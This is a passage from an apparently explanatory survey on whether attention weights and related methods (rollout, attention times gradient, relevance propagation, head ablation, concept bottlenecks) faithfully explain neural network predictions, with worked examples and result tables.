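Raising λ pushes the weights further apart. On four datasets, the rival networks matched the original's F1 scores, and their predicted probabilities differed from the original's by an average of 0.014 to 0.036. Their weights differed by 0.41 to 0.51, out of a maximum possible difference of 0.69. A network trained to use different weights can therefore make nearly the same predictions. On most of the datasets, though, moving the weights that far changed the predictions more than expected from the hand-edited examples.

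Attention weights vary somewhat between training runs even when nobody is trying to make them differ. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same network eight times from different random starting values. On short film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), the weights were fairly stable. On notes from patients without diabetes, they varied so much between runs that it was less surprising that Jain and Wallace had found large differences in those notes.

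The objection to hand-edited weights only partly applies to these networks. Unlike erasure tests, the edits do not give the network an unfamiliar text. The hidden states stay the same and the final layer only adds up contributions, so the formula above gives the exact effect of any set of weights. The edits therefore correctly show how much the output depends on the weights, given those states, but not whether a complete network could be trained to produce such weights, which the rival networks tested.

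Researchers have since moved from viewing attention maps to altering the attention inside a model, which is now standard. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes the 2019 studies as part of the reason for this change. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) altered attention in small language models of up to 3.2 billion parameters. They increased the attention on prepositions, articles and punctuation by 16% to 24%, because earlier work had suggested that these help a model retain context. Two models predicted no better, a third seemed to get slightly worse, and the effects on a fourth roughly cancelled out. However, Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase only for tokens five positions apart and measured its effects over longer distances, where the increase may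 have been smaller.

### Removing the parts with the most weight

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test. They tested only whether the weights identify the hidden states that matter most to the later layers, whatever words those states represent. They set one weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. The models sorted questions by topic or predicted the ratings attached to reviews, with five or ten possible classes.

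In the main models, the last attention layer assigned weights to whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per text. Removing the sentence with the largest weight changed between 9% and 14% of decisions, compared with about 2% to 5% for another sentence chosen at random. The largest weight was therefore better than chance at identifying a sentence that affected the decision, but in more than 80% of cases neither removal changed it.

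Part of the reason is redundancy, which also affects other erasure tests. A question about basketball, for example, may mention the sport in several sentences. Serrano and Smith therefore removed hidden states one by one, largest weight first, until the decision changed. They then repeated the test, ordering the states by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In every model with an encoder, the texts where the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. The attention order often removed far more states than necessary to change the decision. When the models assigned weights to hundreds of individual words, they frequently had to remove a large share of them, including many with tiny weights.

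The encoder made a large difference here too. Decisions changed sooner when the encoder combined each word with only two neighbours on either side, and sooner still when there was no encoder. Without an encoder, attention generally ranked the words about as well as the gradient or better. These results suggest that the encoder's mixing of words is a main cause of the problem. They are stronger evidence for this than the correlations because they don't depend on treating another importance score as correct.

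### Why some outputs hardly moved

If the encoder spreads the evidence across the whole text, changing the attention weights will make little difference to the prediction. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, checked this by passing each hidden state through the final layer by itself. On AG News, a single state gave the correct class an average probability of 0.89. If every state in a text gives a probability between 0.88 and 0.90, every weighted average of them does too, so no choice of weights can change the predicted class. In one film review they plotted, even neutral words had states that gave almost the same probability as the whole review.

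On other tasks the states differed more, and the weights mattered more. For Anemia the average was 0.57, close to an even guess. Shuffling the weights after training lowered F1 by 22.4 points on Anemia, 13.4 on IMDb and 3.9 on AG News. On Diabetes, any change to the weights reduced F1 to zero. The finding that shuffled weights leave outputs nearly unchanged therefore holds for many individual texts and some whole tasks, but not for recurrent networks in general.

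Tutek and Šnajder conclude that training a network to classify does not reward it for keeping information about each word in that word's hidden state. They added training objectives that reward this, which a later section covers.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Jain and Wallace argued that if very different weights give the same output, nobody can say that the network made its prediction because of its original weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter answered that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", and that finding a second explanation does not make the first false. Developers still rely on this reply. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) offers the attention weights on the sentences of a legal case as a partial explanation of which laws apply, and tests them by removing the sentences with the largest weights.

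Wiegreffe and Pinter are right that requiring an explanation to be unique is too strict. A lender may have thousands of near-optimal trees that refuse the same applicant for different reasons, but the path through the tree it uses is still faithful to that tree. Similarly, the existence of a rival network doesn't show whether the original network's weights explain that original network.

Editing the weights by hand is different because it leaves the network and its hidden states unchanged. If the weight can move from "waste" to "was" without affecting the verdict, the verdict did not depend on putting the weight on "waste". The original map still correctly records the weights used, but it does not justify telling a reader that the network classed the review as negative because of "waste". Jain and Wallace allow for one exception, in which a text contains several sufficient reasons and each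 map shows one of them. That could be true of two damning phrases in the same review, but it is hard to believe of "was", whose hidden state probably carried information from elsewhere in the text.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's best evidence for attention comes from a test without this mixing. They built a simple network that processes each word separately, gave it a fixed set of weights for every text, and trained the rest. If a set of weights falls on words that are informative in themselves, the simple network should do well. These are its F1 scores:

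| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Rival recurrent network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the original network's weights than with weights it learned itself. The rival's weights did much worse than the original's on three of the four tasks, and worse than equal weights on the two film datasets. On Anemia they did as well as the original's, perhaps because they had stayed closer to the original's on that task.

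These results show that learned attention weights are not arbitrary, but they do not establish that the weights are faithful, because the tests measure how useful the highlighted words are to another network. One of the rivals classified IMDb reviews as accurately as the original, with an F1 of 0.906. Yet its heat maps would emphasise words that are weak evidence of whether a review is positive, because the useful information had reached those words' hidden states from other words.

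Such a network's larger weights can still indicate which hidden states are more informative about its output. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022) pooled the states with the largest weight in each text, then those with the second-largest, and so on, and estimated how much information each pool contained about the network's output. The average correlation between the order of the weights and the order of the information was 0.80 with additive attention and 0.45 with dot-product attention. When they trained rivals using Wiegreffe and Pinter's method, the correlation fell by no more than 0.09. An original network and its rival can therefore have very different weights, even though the larger weights in both tend to fall on more informative states. Because the method pools many texts, it measures a general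 tendency and cannot confirm that any single heat map is reliable. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that the link from hidden states back to words is still missing.

### What attention adds to accuracy

A component can improve predictions without explaining them, so Wiegreffe and Pinter also measured how much attention contributed to performance. They trained the same recurrent networks with equal weights on every hidden state and compared the F1 scores. The last column of this table adds a result from Tutek and Šnajder, who trained networks with attention as usual and then replaced the learned weights with equal ones.

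| Task | Learned weights | Equal weights throughout training | F1 lost when equal weights replace learned ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | 2.3 points |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | 9.8 points |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 2.8 points |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 10.0 points |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 21.6 points |
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | F1 falls to zero |

Attention added less than one point on the first three tasks and almost seven on Diabetes. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the two news datasets were unsuitable for the debate because attention is not an explanation when the task doesn't need it.

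The last column suggests that this goes too far. The two studies used slightly different networks, so small differences between the columns mean little, but the contrast on 20 Newsgroups is large. A network trained with equal attention weights from the start loses less than a point because its other components adapt, while one that has already learned to use attention loses about ten points without it. That network depends on attention even though the task does not require it, so it still makes sense to ask whether its weights explain its predictions.

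Attention can also be easier to interpret in a less accurate model. In Serrano and Smith's tests, attention ranked the words best in the models without an encoder, which were less accurate than the recurrent versions on all four datasets.

| Dataset | Recurrent encoder | No encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo question topics | 74.6% | 73.1% |
| IMDb ratings | 50.3% | 46.1% |
| Amazon ratings | 56.9% | 51.2% |
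| Yelp ratings | 63.0% | 58.6% |

Jain and Wallace found that their averaging models performed about as well as recurrent ones on classification but much worse on question answering. This fits the limits of averaging models, since an answer often depends on how words relate to one another.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's simple network came closer to avoiding the loss. With weights from the recurrent network, it scored 0.905 on IMDb, against the recurrent network's 0.902, but it was 0.7 points behind on SST and Anemia and 2.2 points behind on Diabetes. It processes each word separately, so the final score it gives a text is an exact sum of one contribution per word, much like the sum of curves in an explainable boosting machine. A recurrent network still computes the weights, though, so a reader can see how much each word counted but not why it received that weight.

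## Attention in transformers with many layers

Many of the networks in the 2019 tests had a single attention layer between the words and the prediction. Language models now have dozens of layers. Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32. BERT has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, so one text produces 144 sets of weights. Some researchers have tried to combine these weights into one score per word. Others alter or remove parts of the network and measure what changes.

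### Why one layer's weights say little

In a transformer layer, every position in the text attends to other positions. Each head computes its own weights and its own weighted average, and the layer combines the results. A residual connection then adds the combined result to the position's existing vector. Next, a small feed-forward network processes each position separately, and a second residual connection adds the network's output to its input. The resulting vectors go to the next layer.

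By the tenth layer, a position has taken in information from other positions nine times. A weight of 0.8 on the position of "good" therefore applies to everything collected there, which may include the "not" before it. Recurrent encoders caused the same problem in the 2019 tests, but a transformer mixes information between words again in every layer. The weights also leave out the residual connection, which bypasses attention and carries a position's own vector into the next layer even when that position attends only to other words.

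The heads often concentrate on different parts of a text, so anyone drawing a single map has to average them, take the largest weight or choose one head. Lopardo and colleagues also review theoretical work suggesting that training need not produce informative weights. In one task, recognising correctly nested brackets, a transformer could reach high accuracy with a nearly random attention pattern in one layer. In another, learning topics from text, a transformer with equal weights on every word came close to the lowest possible loss because its other parts compensated.

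### Attention sinks

Some positions, called attention sinks, receive large weights in many layers although they carry almost no content. The most common sink is the first token of a text, but separators and punctuation marks can also be sinks.

Sinks arise partly because softmax makes the weights add up to 1. A head that links verbs to their objects has to put its weight somewhere even when there is no verb to link. Training can solve this by making one position attract the spare weight and giving that position a value vector (the vector the head averages) close to zero. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its weight on a first token whose value vector has length 0.05, and the other 0.1 on words whose value vectors have length 1. Its output has length at most 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.145, so the head adds little to the position's old vector, which the bypass carries forward nearly unchanged. Kobayashi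 and colleagues measured short vectors for BERT's separator, which fits this pattern. Federico Barbero and colleagues argued in 2025 that sinks are useful because they limit over-mixing, in which repeated averaging makes the vectors of different words too similar.

A heat map would shade the sink darkest, and an erasure test could also overstate the sink's importance. If a researcher masks the first token, softmax moves its attention weight of 0.9 onto the other words, and the head's output can grow from 0.145 to as much as 1. The prediction may then change a great deal even though the masked token contained no information about the text.

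### Attention rollout

Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed attention rollout in 2020 to trace weights back through the layers to the input words. It has three steps:

1. Average the heads in each layer to get a matrix A, with one row for each position that attends and one column for each position it attends to.
2. Allow for the bypass by mixing A equally with the identity matrix I, in which every position attends only to itself: Â = ½A + ½I.
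3. Multiply the matrices of all L layers: rollout = Â_L × … × Â₂ × Â₁.

Suppose a model with two layers reads "not good" from left to right and makes its prediction at the last position. The first word can attend only to itself, so only the attention weights at the position of "good" vary.

| Weights at the position of "good" | On "not" | On "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Layer 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
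| Layer 1 with bypass | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Layer 2 with bypass | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Rollout | 0.335 | 0.665 |

"Not" receives 0.05 directly in layer 2. It also receives 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285 through the position of "good", which already contained part of "not" from layer 1. The total is 0.335, over three times the weight in the last layer alone. Without the bypass, it would be 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64. The result depends heavily on the assumption that half of the information takes the bypass, which nobody has measured for this model.

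Depth creates another problem for rollout. If 32 layers all had the same weights as layer 1, the share left on "good" would be 0.7³², or about 0.001%. In a model that reads from left to right, each multiplication can move weight only towards earlier words. Rollout therefore tends to favour the first token regardless of the text, and attention sinks make this happen in fewer layers. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adds that rollout sums the influence along every path through the network. In a long text, many weak signals can accumulate and blur the map.

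Rollout also ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward networks. In image tests, *XAI for Transformers* (2022) found that raw attention and rollout assigned more relevance to uninformative background than better methods did, and concentrated it less on the digit that mattered. A related method, attention flow, treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and calculates how much could flow from each word to the output. *Generalized Attention Flow* (2025) changes the capacities to include gradients, which add information about the output.

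### Multiplying attention by gradients

The gradient of the output with respect to an attention weight measures how the output responds to a small increase in that weight. In a network with one attention layer and a linear output, multiplying each word's weight by its gradient gives the word's exact contribution. For the review "It drags badly", this gives the values calculated earlier: +0.07 for "It", −0.4 for "drags" and −0.1 for "badly".

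For a transformer, a common version averages these products over all L layers and H heads:

M = (1/LH) Σ A × max(0, ∂y/∂A)

Here y is the score of the class that the method explains, and the multiplication is entry by entry. Setting negative gradients to zero keeps only the evidence for that class. If y is the score for a negative verdict, "drags" gets 0.4, "badly" gets 0.1 and "It" gets 0. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, point out that the products approximate contributions only if the rest of the network behaves almost linearly, which is less certain when many layers follow.

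Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, tested whether such scores correctly indicate if an input raises or lowers the model's confidence in its prediction. They removed the input with the largest score and checked whether confidence moved the way the score implied. Attention weights are always positive, so a mismatch means that the input with the most attention had been lowering the model's confidence.

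| Score | Yelp reviews | AG News | Questions about images (VQA 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Weight × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

Multiplying attention weights by the size of the gradient helped even without its sign, so part of the improvement came from choosing inputs that mattered more. The test also suits this method, because one of the three ways Liu and colleagues removed an input was to set its attention weight to zero, and weight times gradient estimates the effect of that change. Still, a reader who took the darkest part of a raw attention map as a reason for the prediction would often have been wrong about whether it supported or opposed that prediction. The usual measures, including comprehensiveness and sufficiency, did not detect these errors.

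The text models in this study were recurrent or convolutional, and the only transformers answered questions about images. Attention times gradient produced violations about 14 percentage points more often in the transformers. When the researchers added layers to the text models, violations increased for almost every method.

In the 2024 proof described earlier, Lopardo and colleagues derived the mismatch for a network with a single attention layer, so depth is not its only cause. They also applied seven scoring methods to the sentence "attention based explanations are popular but questionable". All seven gave "questionable" a high score, but only LIME and the gradient multiplied by the input showed that the word counted against a positive classification.

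### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output score and divides it backwards through the network until every input word has a share. In a linear layer, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of input i to unit j, and Rⱼ is the relevance of that unit. If two inputs contribute 4 and −1 to a unit with a relevance of 6, they receive 8 and −2. The total stays at 6, and the negative share means that the second input worked against the result.

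Attention is harder because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. Reduan Achtibat and colleagues introduced rules for this in 2024 under the name AttnLRP. At each attention layer, the method works backwards as follows:

1. It gives half the relevance of the layer's output to the attention weights and half to the value vectors.
2. It passes the weights' half back through softmax. The score sₜ behind weight αₜ receives sₜ × (R(αₜ) − αₜ Σ R(αᵤ)), where R(αₜ) is the relevance of the weight and the sum covers all the weights in the row.
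3. It splits the relevance of each score equally between the query and the key that produced it.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) showed that the equal split can give different explanations of the same function. For example, a network that computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 as (2 × 3) × 4 gives the 4 a relevance of 12 and the other numbers 6 each. One that computes it as 2 × (3 × 4) gives the 2 a relevance of 12. Setting any of the three numbers to zero would remove the whole 24, so the unequal relevances don't reflect a real difference between them. The researchers then built two simplified attention networks that computed the same function in different orders, and the correlation between their AttnLRP maps was only 0.79.

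An older variant, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the value vectors. You et al. compared both variants with rollout on BERT. They measured how well each method's scores correlated with the effect of leaving out one word at a time. They also removed words gradually, once starting with the least important and once with the most important, and recorded how much higher the model's output stayed in the first case.

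| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDb | Difference in output, SST | Difference in output, IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Leaving out one word | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

Rollout did worst of the three on both measures. The correlations are weaker evidence for choosing between AttnLRP and CP-LRP, because leaving out single words was a poor guide on the long IMDb reviews. When the researchers removed many words, both relevance methods scored about twice as high as leaving out single words did, probably because long reviews often repeat their verdict.

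The rules are also still incomplete. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) found that earlier versions of LRP for transformers ignored the signals that encode word order, so some relevance disappeared on the way back to the input.

### Comparisons on language models

Lan and colleagues proposed a simpler score called MACS, which is higher for words that receive strong attention in every layer. For each word and layer, it takes the largest weight from any head, multiplies it by 0.8 and adds 0.2. It then multiplies the results across layers. With two layers, a word with top weights of 0.9 and 0.8 scores 0.92 × 0.84 = 0.77, while one with 0.9 and 0 scores 0.92 × 0.2 = 0.18.

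They tested it on Llama 3.1-8B with 350 questions whose answers appear in a given passage. They measured how well each method ranked the words of the correct answer, and how much more of the model's original response remained when they masked the least important words instead of the most important ones.

| Method | Finding the answer words | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.113 | −0.006 |
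| Rollout | 0.147 | 0.082 |
| AtMan (suppresses attention to each word and measures the effect) | 0.315 | 0.055 |
| AttnLRP | 0.565 | 0.323 |
| MACS | 0.601 | 0.315 |

MACS was about as faithful as AttnLRP and slowed the model by 23%, compared with 53% for AttnLRP. The first column, where MACS leads, measures whether a map highlights what a person would expect, which is closer to plausibility. The test also covered only the words of the passage, not special tokens, so it left out the positions where sinks are most common. MACS uses neither gradients nor value vectors, so it cannot show whether a word counted for or against an output.

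In *PR-XAI*, Azarkhalili, Li and Libbrecht (2026) apply PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. They treat each word at each layer as a page and use attention times gradient to set the strength of the links. On five text classification tasks, they masked between 10% and 90% of the words, most important first, and averaged the fall in the predicted probability. Their method ranked first of 16 on four tasks, but often by a small margin. On IMDb the average fall was 0.380, compared with 0.354 for rollout and 0.329 for raw attention. Rollout even beat several gradient-based methods there. The comparison had no random baseline, so it is unclear how much of the 0.329 fall would also result from masking words at random. The method also works only for models such as BERT, in which words attend in both directions. In models that read from left to right, the links run one way and importance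 builds up on later words.

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) show why a random baseline matters. They examined a "soft" version of sufficiency, which keeps each word with a probability equal to its importance score and checks how close the output stays to the original. A method that gives every word a high score keeps more of the text and does better for that reason alone. On film reviews, assigning importance at random kept an average of 80 words and scored 0.132, while three standard gradient methods kept about 20 words and scored less than 0.09.

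Their correction raises all of a method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same share of words. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.25 keep 53% of words on average, while their square roots, 0.9 and 0.5, keep 70%. With this correction, random scores came last on sufficiency for both models tested, Llama and Mistral. But on the matching version of comprehensiveness, random scores still beat three of the eight real methods on one model and two on the other. Huang and Chan's method, Grad-ELLM, which combines attention, value vectors and gradients, had the best average on comprehensiveness for both models. No method led consistently on sufficiency. The methods beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than about half of the words, so these results give little support to an explanation that highlights five words in a long text.

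### Removing whole attention layers

Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, removed up to 16 attention layers from five language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, starting with the layers that changed their input least. On eight tasks, removing as many as eight layers usually lowered accuracy by less than six points. A heat map from one of those layers would show a computation that the model barely needs. Feed-forward layers, which rollout ignores, matter much more. In earlier work they cite, removing eight attention layers from Mistral lowered its average accuracy from 70.3% to 69.7%, but removing eight feed-forward layers lowered it to 53.4%.

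Tropeano and colleagues also tested whether post-hoc explanations stayed faithful. These are the results for LIME on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

| Attention layers removed | Llama-2: accuracy | Llama-2: comprehensiveness | Llama-3: accuracy | Llama-3: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 0.282 | 82.1% | 0.384 |
| 1 | 77.7% | 0.267 | 82.0% | 0.088 |
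| 4 | 77.9% | 0.294 | 82.2% | 0.342 |
| 8 | 76.5% | 0.112 | 82.3% | 0.336 |
| 12 | 74.7% | 0.076 | 80.0% | 0.333 |
| 16 | 64.6% | −0.004 | 80.7% | 0.373 |

Accuracy was a poor guide to comprehensiveness. On one task, removing one layer from Llama-3 cut its comprehensiveness by three quarters with almost no effect on accuracy, and removing three more layers restored most of its comprehensiveness. On other tasks, removing layers sometimes increased comprehensiveness. The agreement between LIME's top words and those people had marked as relevant stayed fairly stable, so measuring plausibility would not have revealed these changes.

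A lower comprehensiveness score does not prove that a pruned model's explanations became less faithful. Comprehensiveness measures a fall in the model's confidence, and if pruning leaves the model less confident to begin with, its confidence has less room to fall. Tropeano and colleagues suggest that this partly explains the lower scores. A developer who prunes a model should at least repeat the faithfulness tests, since earlier results may no longer apply.

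### Switching off single heads

Researchers can run the same kind of experiment on one head at a time. They replace the head's output, let the rest of the network run as usual, and compare the model's performance before and after. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a dataset, which is closer to what later layers normally receive. Researchers can also substitute the head's output from a different text to see whether the prediction changes accordingly.

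Intervention experiments test ideas that come from looking at attention maps. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* describes heads in BERT that link verbs to their objects, such as "baked" to "cake". The weights suggest what such a head does, but only an intervention can show whether the model depends on it. In 2019, Paul Michel and colleagues switched off heads one by one and found that most of BERT's 144 heads contributed very little by themselves. Elena Voita and colleagues instead trained a model to use as few heads as possible, which also left a small number of specialised ones. This takes fewer tests, but the result depends on how strongly training penalises each extra head.

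If switching off a head has little effect, the head may still be important. Suppose two heads detect negation and later layers need only one. Switching off either head changes nothing, but switching off both might lower accuracy by 20 points. Testing every pair would reveal this, but BERT has 10,296 pairs of heads, and more than two heads may do the same job. Later layers can also compensate for a missing head, so its measured importance depends on which other heads are present.

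A large effect from ablating a head can also mislead. If later layers have never received zeros from that head, the model may fail because the input is unfamiliar, as it may when an erasure test deletes half a text. Mean ablation reduces this risk but does not remove it, since an average of many outputs may not resemble any one of them. A head can also do several jobs, and a drop in accuracy does not show which of them the model was missing.

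## Neural networks trained to be readable and what they lose

Attention maps and erasure tests are hard to interpret partly because trained networks spread information across many words, heads and layers. Researchers can instead constrain training so that the network itself is easier to read. For text, images and code, a small decision tree on the raw input can't replace a network, so the fairest way to measure what the constraint loses is to compare the network with one of the same kind trained without it.

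### Keeping hidden states apart

Attention weights hardly matter when the hidden states in a text are nearly the same. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured this similarity with conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of them all. A cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Across 14 tasks, ordinary recurrent networks had a conicity of 0.43 to 0.77, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors pointing in random directions.

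The researchers tried two ways of lowering conicity. Their Diversity network adds a penalty proportional to conicity to the training loss. Their Orthogonal network removes the part of each new hidden state that points in the same direction as the average of the earlier ones. For example, if the earlier states average (1, 0) and the new one is (0.8, 0.6), the network keeps only (0, 0.6).

| Task | Ordinary recurrent | Diversity | Orthogonal | Each word read separately |
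|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film sentences (SST) | 81.8% | 80.0% | 80.1% | 80.1% |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 89.5% | 88.5% | 88.7% | 88.3% |
| Anemia | 88.5% | 90.1% | 90.2% | 88.3% |
| Diabetes | 92.3% | 92.0% | 87.1% | 85.4% |
| Questions about CNN articles | 63.1% | 58.2% | 54.3% | 37.4% |

Across the 14 tasks, the Diversity network was on average about half a point less accurate than its counterpart, but it was almost five points less accurate on the CNN questions. On the two film datasets, it was hardly better than a network that reads each word separately and is easier to explain.

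Shuffling the attention weights now changed the output much more, and removing hidden states in order of attention weight changed decisions sooner. Both results follow almost directly from making the states differ. They don't show that a hidden state describes its own word, because the state for "was" could still carry information from "waste". The researchers got better evidence of that by training a program to find a small set of words sufficient for each prediction. On SST, those words received 62% of the attention in the Diversity network and 35% in the ordinary one. People also preferred the new heat maps in 62% to 99% of comparisons, depending on the task, but this measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

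Tutek and Šnajder approached the same problem by adding a training objective for individual words. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, changed the weighted average itself:

c = Σ αₜ sₜ hₜ

Here sₜ is a learned score that depends only on the word, not its context. On SST, the simplest version raised one recurrent network's F1 from 0.76 to 0.79 but lowered a BERT model's from 0.91 to 0.89. A version with more parameters lowered BERT's F1 to 0.85. On most other tasks, F1 barely changed.

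The attention weights alone became a worse guide to the most important word. With additive attention, deleting the word with the largest weight changed 7.3% of predictions, compared with 8.4% before. But deleting the word with the largest weight times gradient changed 14.0%, up from 11.7%. The formula suggests that this is because a word's contribution now depends on sₜ, which the gradient includes but the attention weight does not. In hospital notes averaging 2,180 words, changing a prediction took about 44 deletions in order of weight times gradient, compared with 220 for a network without the extra scores. The method therefore makes a better explanation possible, but a heat map of the weights alone would not show it.

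### Predicting from a few selected words

A select-then-predict model has two parts. A selector reads the whole text and picks some of the words, and a predictor sees only those. Choosing a word is a yes-or-no decision, which ordinary gradient training cannot adjust smoothly, so the selector can learn by trial and error from a reward:

reward = p(correct label, given the selected words) − α × number of selected words

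Suppose α, the penalty per selected word, is 0.02. If "dull" alone gives the correct label a probability of 0.80, its reward is 0.78. "Dull and lifeless" gives a probability of 0.90 and a reward of 0.84. The full 50-word review gives a probability of 0.95 but a reward of −0.05, so the selector learns to prefer the three-word phrase.

Mohankumar and colleagues used such a selector, which Lei and colleagues introduced in 2016, to find the sufficient words in the test above. Accuracy on the selected words alone was within 5% of accuracy on full texts, even though the selections averaged only 16% to 46% of the text. This is a rough guide to how much accuracy is lost, because the classifiers had learned from full texts. Training the selector and predictor together could give a different result.

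The design guarantees that the predictor did not use the omitted words, so its sufficiency score is always perfect and provides no further evidence. The weakness is that the selector processes the whole review without giving a reason for its choices. It could pick "plot" from every negative review and "actors" from every positive one. The predictor would learn this code and be accurate, and the reward formula would not penalize it. A reader would know which word the predictor received but not why the review counted as negative.

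### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have named, such as whether a photograph shows whiskers or a tail, and then predicts the final answer from those concepts. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020. Training needs labels for both the concepts and the final answer. If the last step is a weighted sum, a reader can see how much each concept contributed. A user can also correct a mistaken concept and get a new prediction.

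Concept-based models lose accuracy when their concepts leave out relevant information. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) consider some loss inevitable when nobody can list concepts that capture everything relevant, which is often the case. For example, knowing only whether an animal has whiskers and a tail is not enough to tell cats from most dogs.

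The model may still learn to use concepts in a misleading way. Suppose it gives whiskers a probability of 0.98 for cats and 0.94 for dogs. Both count as "yes" and are nearly right, so the concept loss hardly changes. But the final layer can separate the animals by checking whether the probability exceeds 0.96. The explanation would be "cat, because it has whiskers", when the classification actually depends on the small difference in probability, a problem called leakage. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) explains that passing on probabilities raises accuracy but also lets through information that can corrupt the concepts and undermine users' corrections. Rounding each concept to yes or no would prevent this leakage but lose the accuracy gained from it. The paper's design replaces the list of numbers with a written caption and keeps the captioning and classification stages independent, so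 training should not reward captions that contain a hidden code for the label.

Other designs openly add a side channel, such as an unlabelled vector, that carries the extra information around the concepts. These models often match black-box models in accuracy. Debot and Marra measure how much such a model depends on the side channel by replacing it with something unrelated to the input and counting how many predictions stay the same. If 600 of 1,000 do, the score is 60%, and the other 40% depended on the side channel's unlabelled information. Models trained only for accuracy scored poorly, but penalising the difference between the two sets of predictions during training raised the scores substantially.

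A side channel can also compensate for a final step that is too simple. If the label is the exclusive-or of two concepts, the concepts contain all the information needed, but a weighted sum cannot express the rule, so the model has to use the side channel. A more flexible final step avoids this but is harder to read. *Chat-CBM* (2025), for example, gives the concepts to a language model, which predicts the label. Users can see and edit the language model's input, but the final step is a black box.

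Researchers have since added concept bottlenecks to full-size language models. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, Guide Labs' 8-billion-parameter model, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They built a library of over 33,000 concepts and a program that labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with them. A concept layer sits between the transformer and the output layer. In Guide Labs' software, the vector that reaches the output layer is the sum of named concepts, unnamed features and a small correction, so each part's contribution to a word's score can be calculated exactly. If the word "judge" scores 3.0, for example, 2.1 might come from the concept "law", 0.8 from unnamed features and 0.1 from the correction.

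Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept layer over a thousandfold range of computing power to measure how much the layer reduced performance. The reduction was small and stayed constant with scale. The finished model's average benchmark score was within about 10% of the averages for open models of similar size. Those models had used 2 to 16 times as much computation, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of readability.

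The unnamed features work like a side channel. Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?*, a developer's review of the model, reports 101,196 of them and 33,732 named concepts. Madsen and colleagues report that larger models sent more of each prediction through the concepts, which suggests that scale may reduce this problem. But the exact sum covers only the last step, so it can show that "law" raised the score of "judge" but not why "law" was active, which depends on the transformer below.

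### Features that get their names after training

On tables, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, avoid the need for concept labels by letting the network find its own features and naming them later:

1. They train an ordinary neural network.
2. They train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds the values in the first network's last hidden layer from a set of features, only some of which are active for any record.
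3. They retrain the final layer to predict from the rebuilt values.
4. They merge the linear steps, so that each feature has one weight for each possible label.
5. For each feature, a rule learner looks for a short description of the training records that activate it strongly.

The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label.

| Dataset | Decision tree | Twin network | XNNTab | XGBoost |
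|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.787 | 0.796 | 0.795 | 0.815 |
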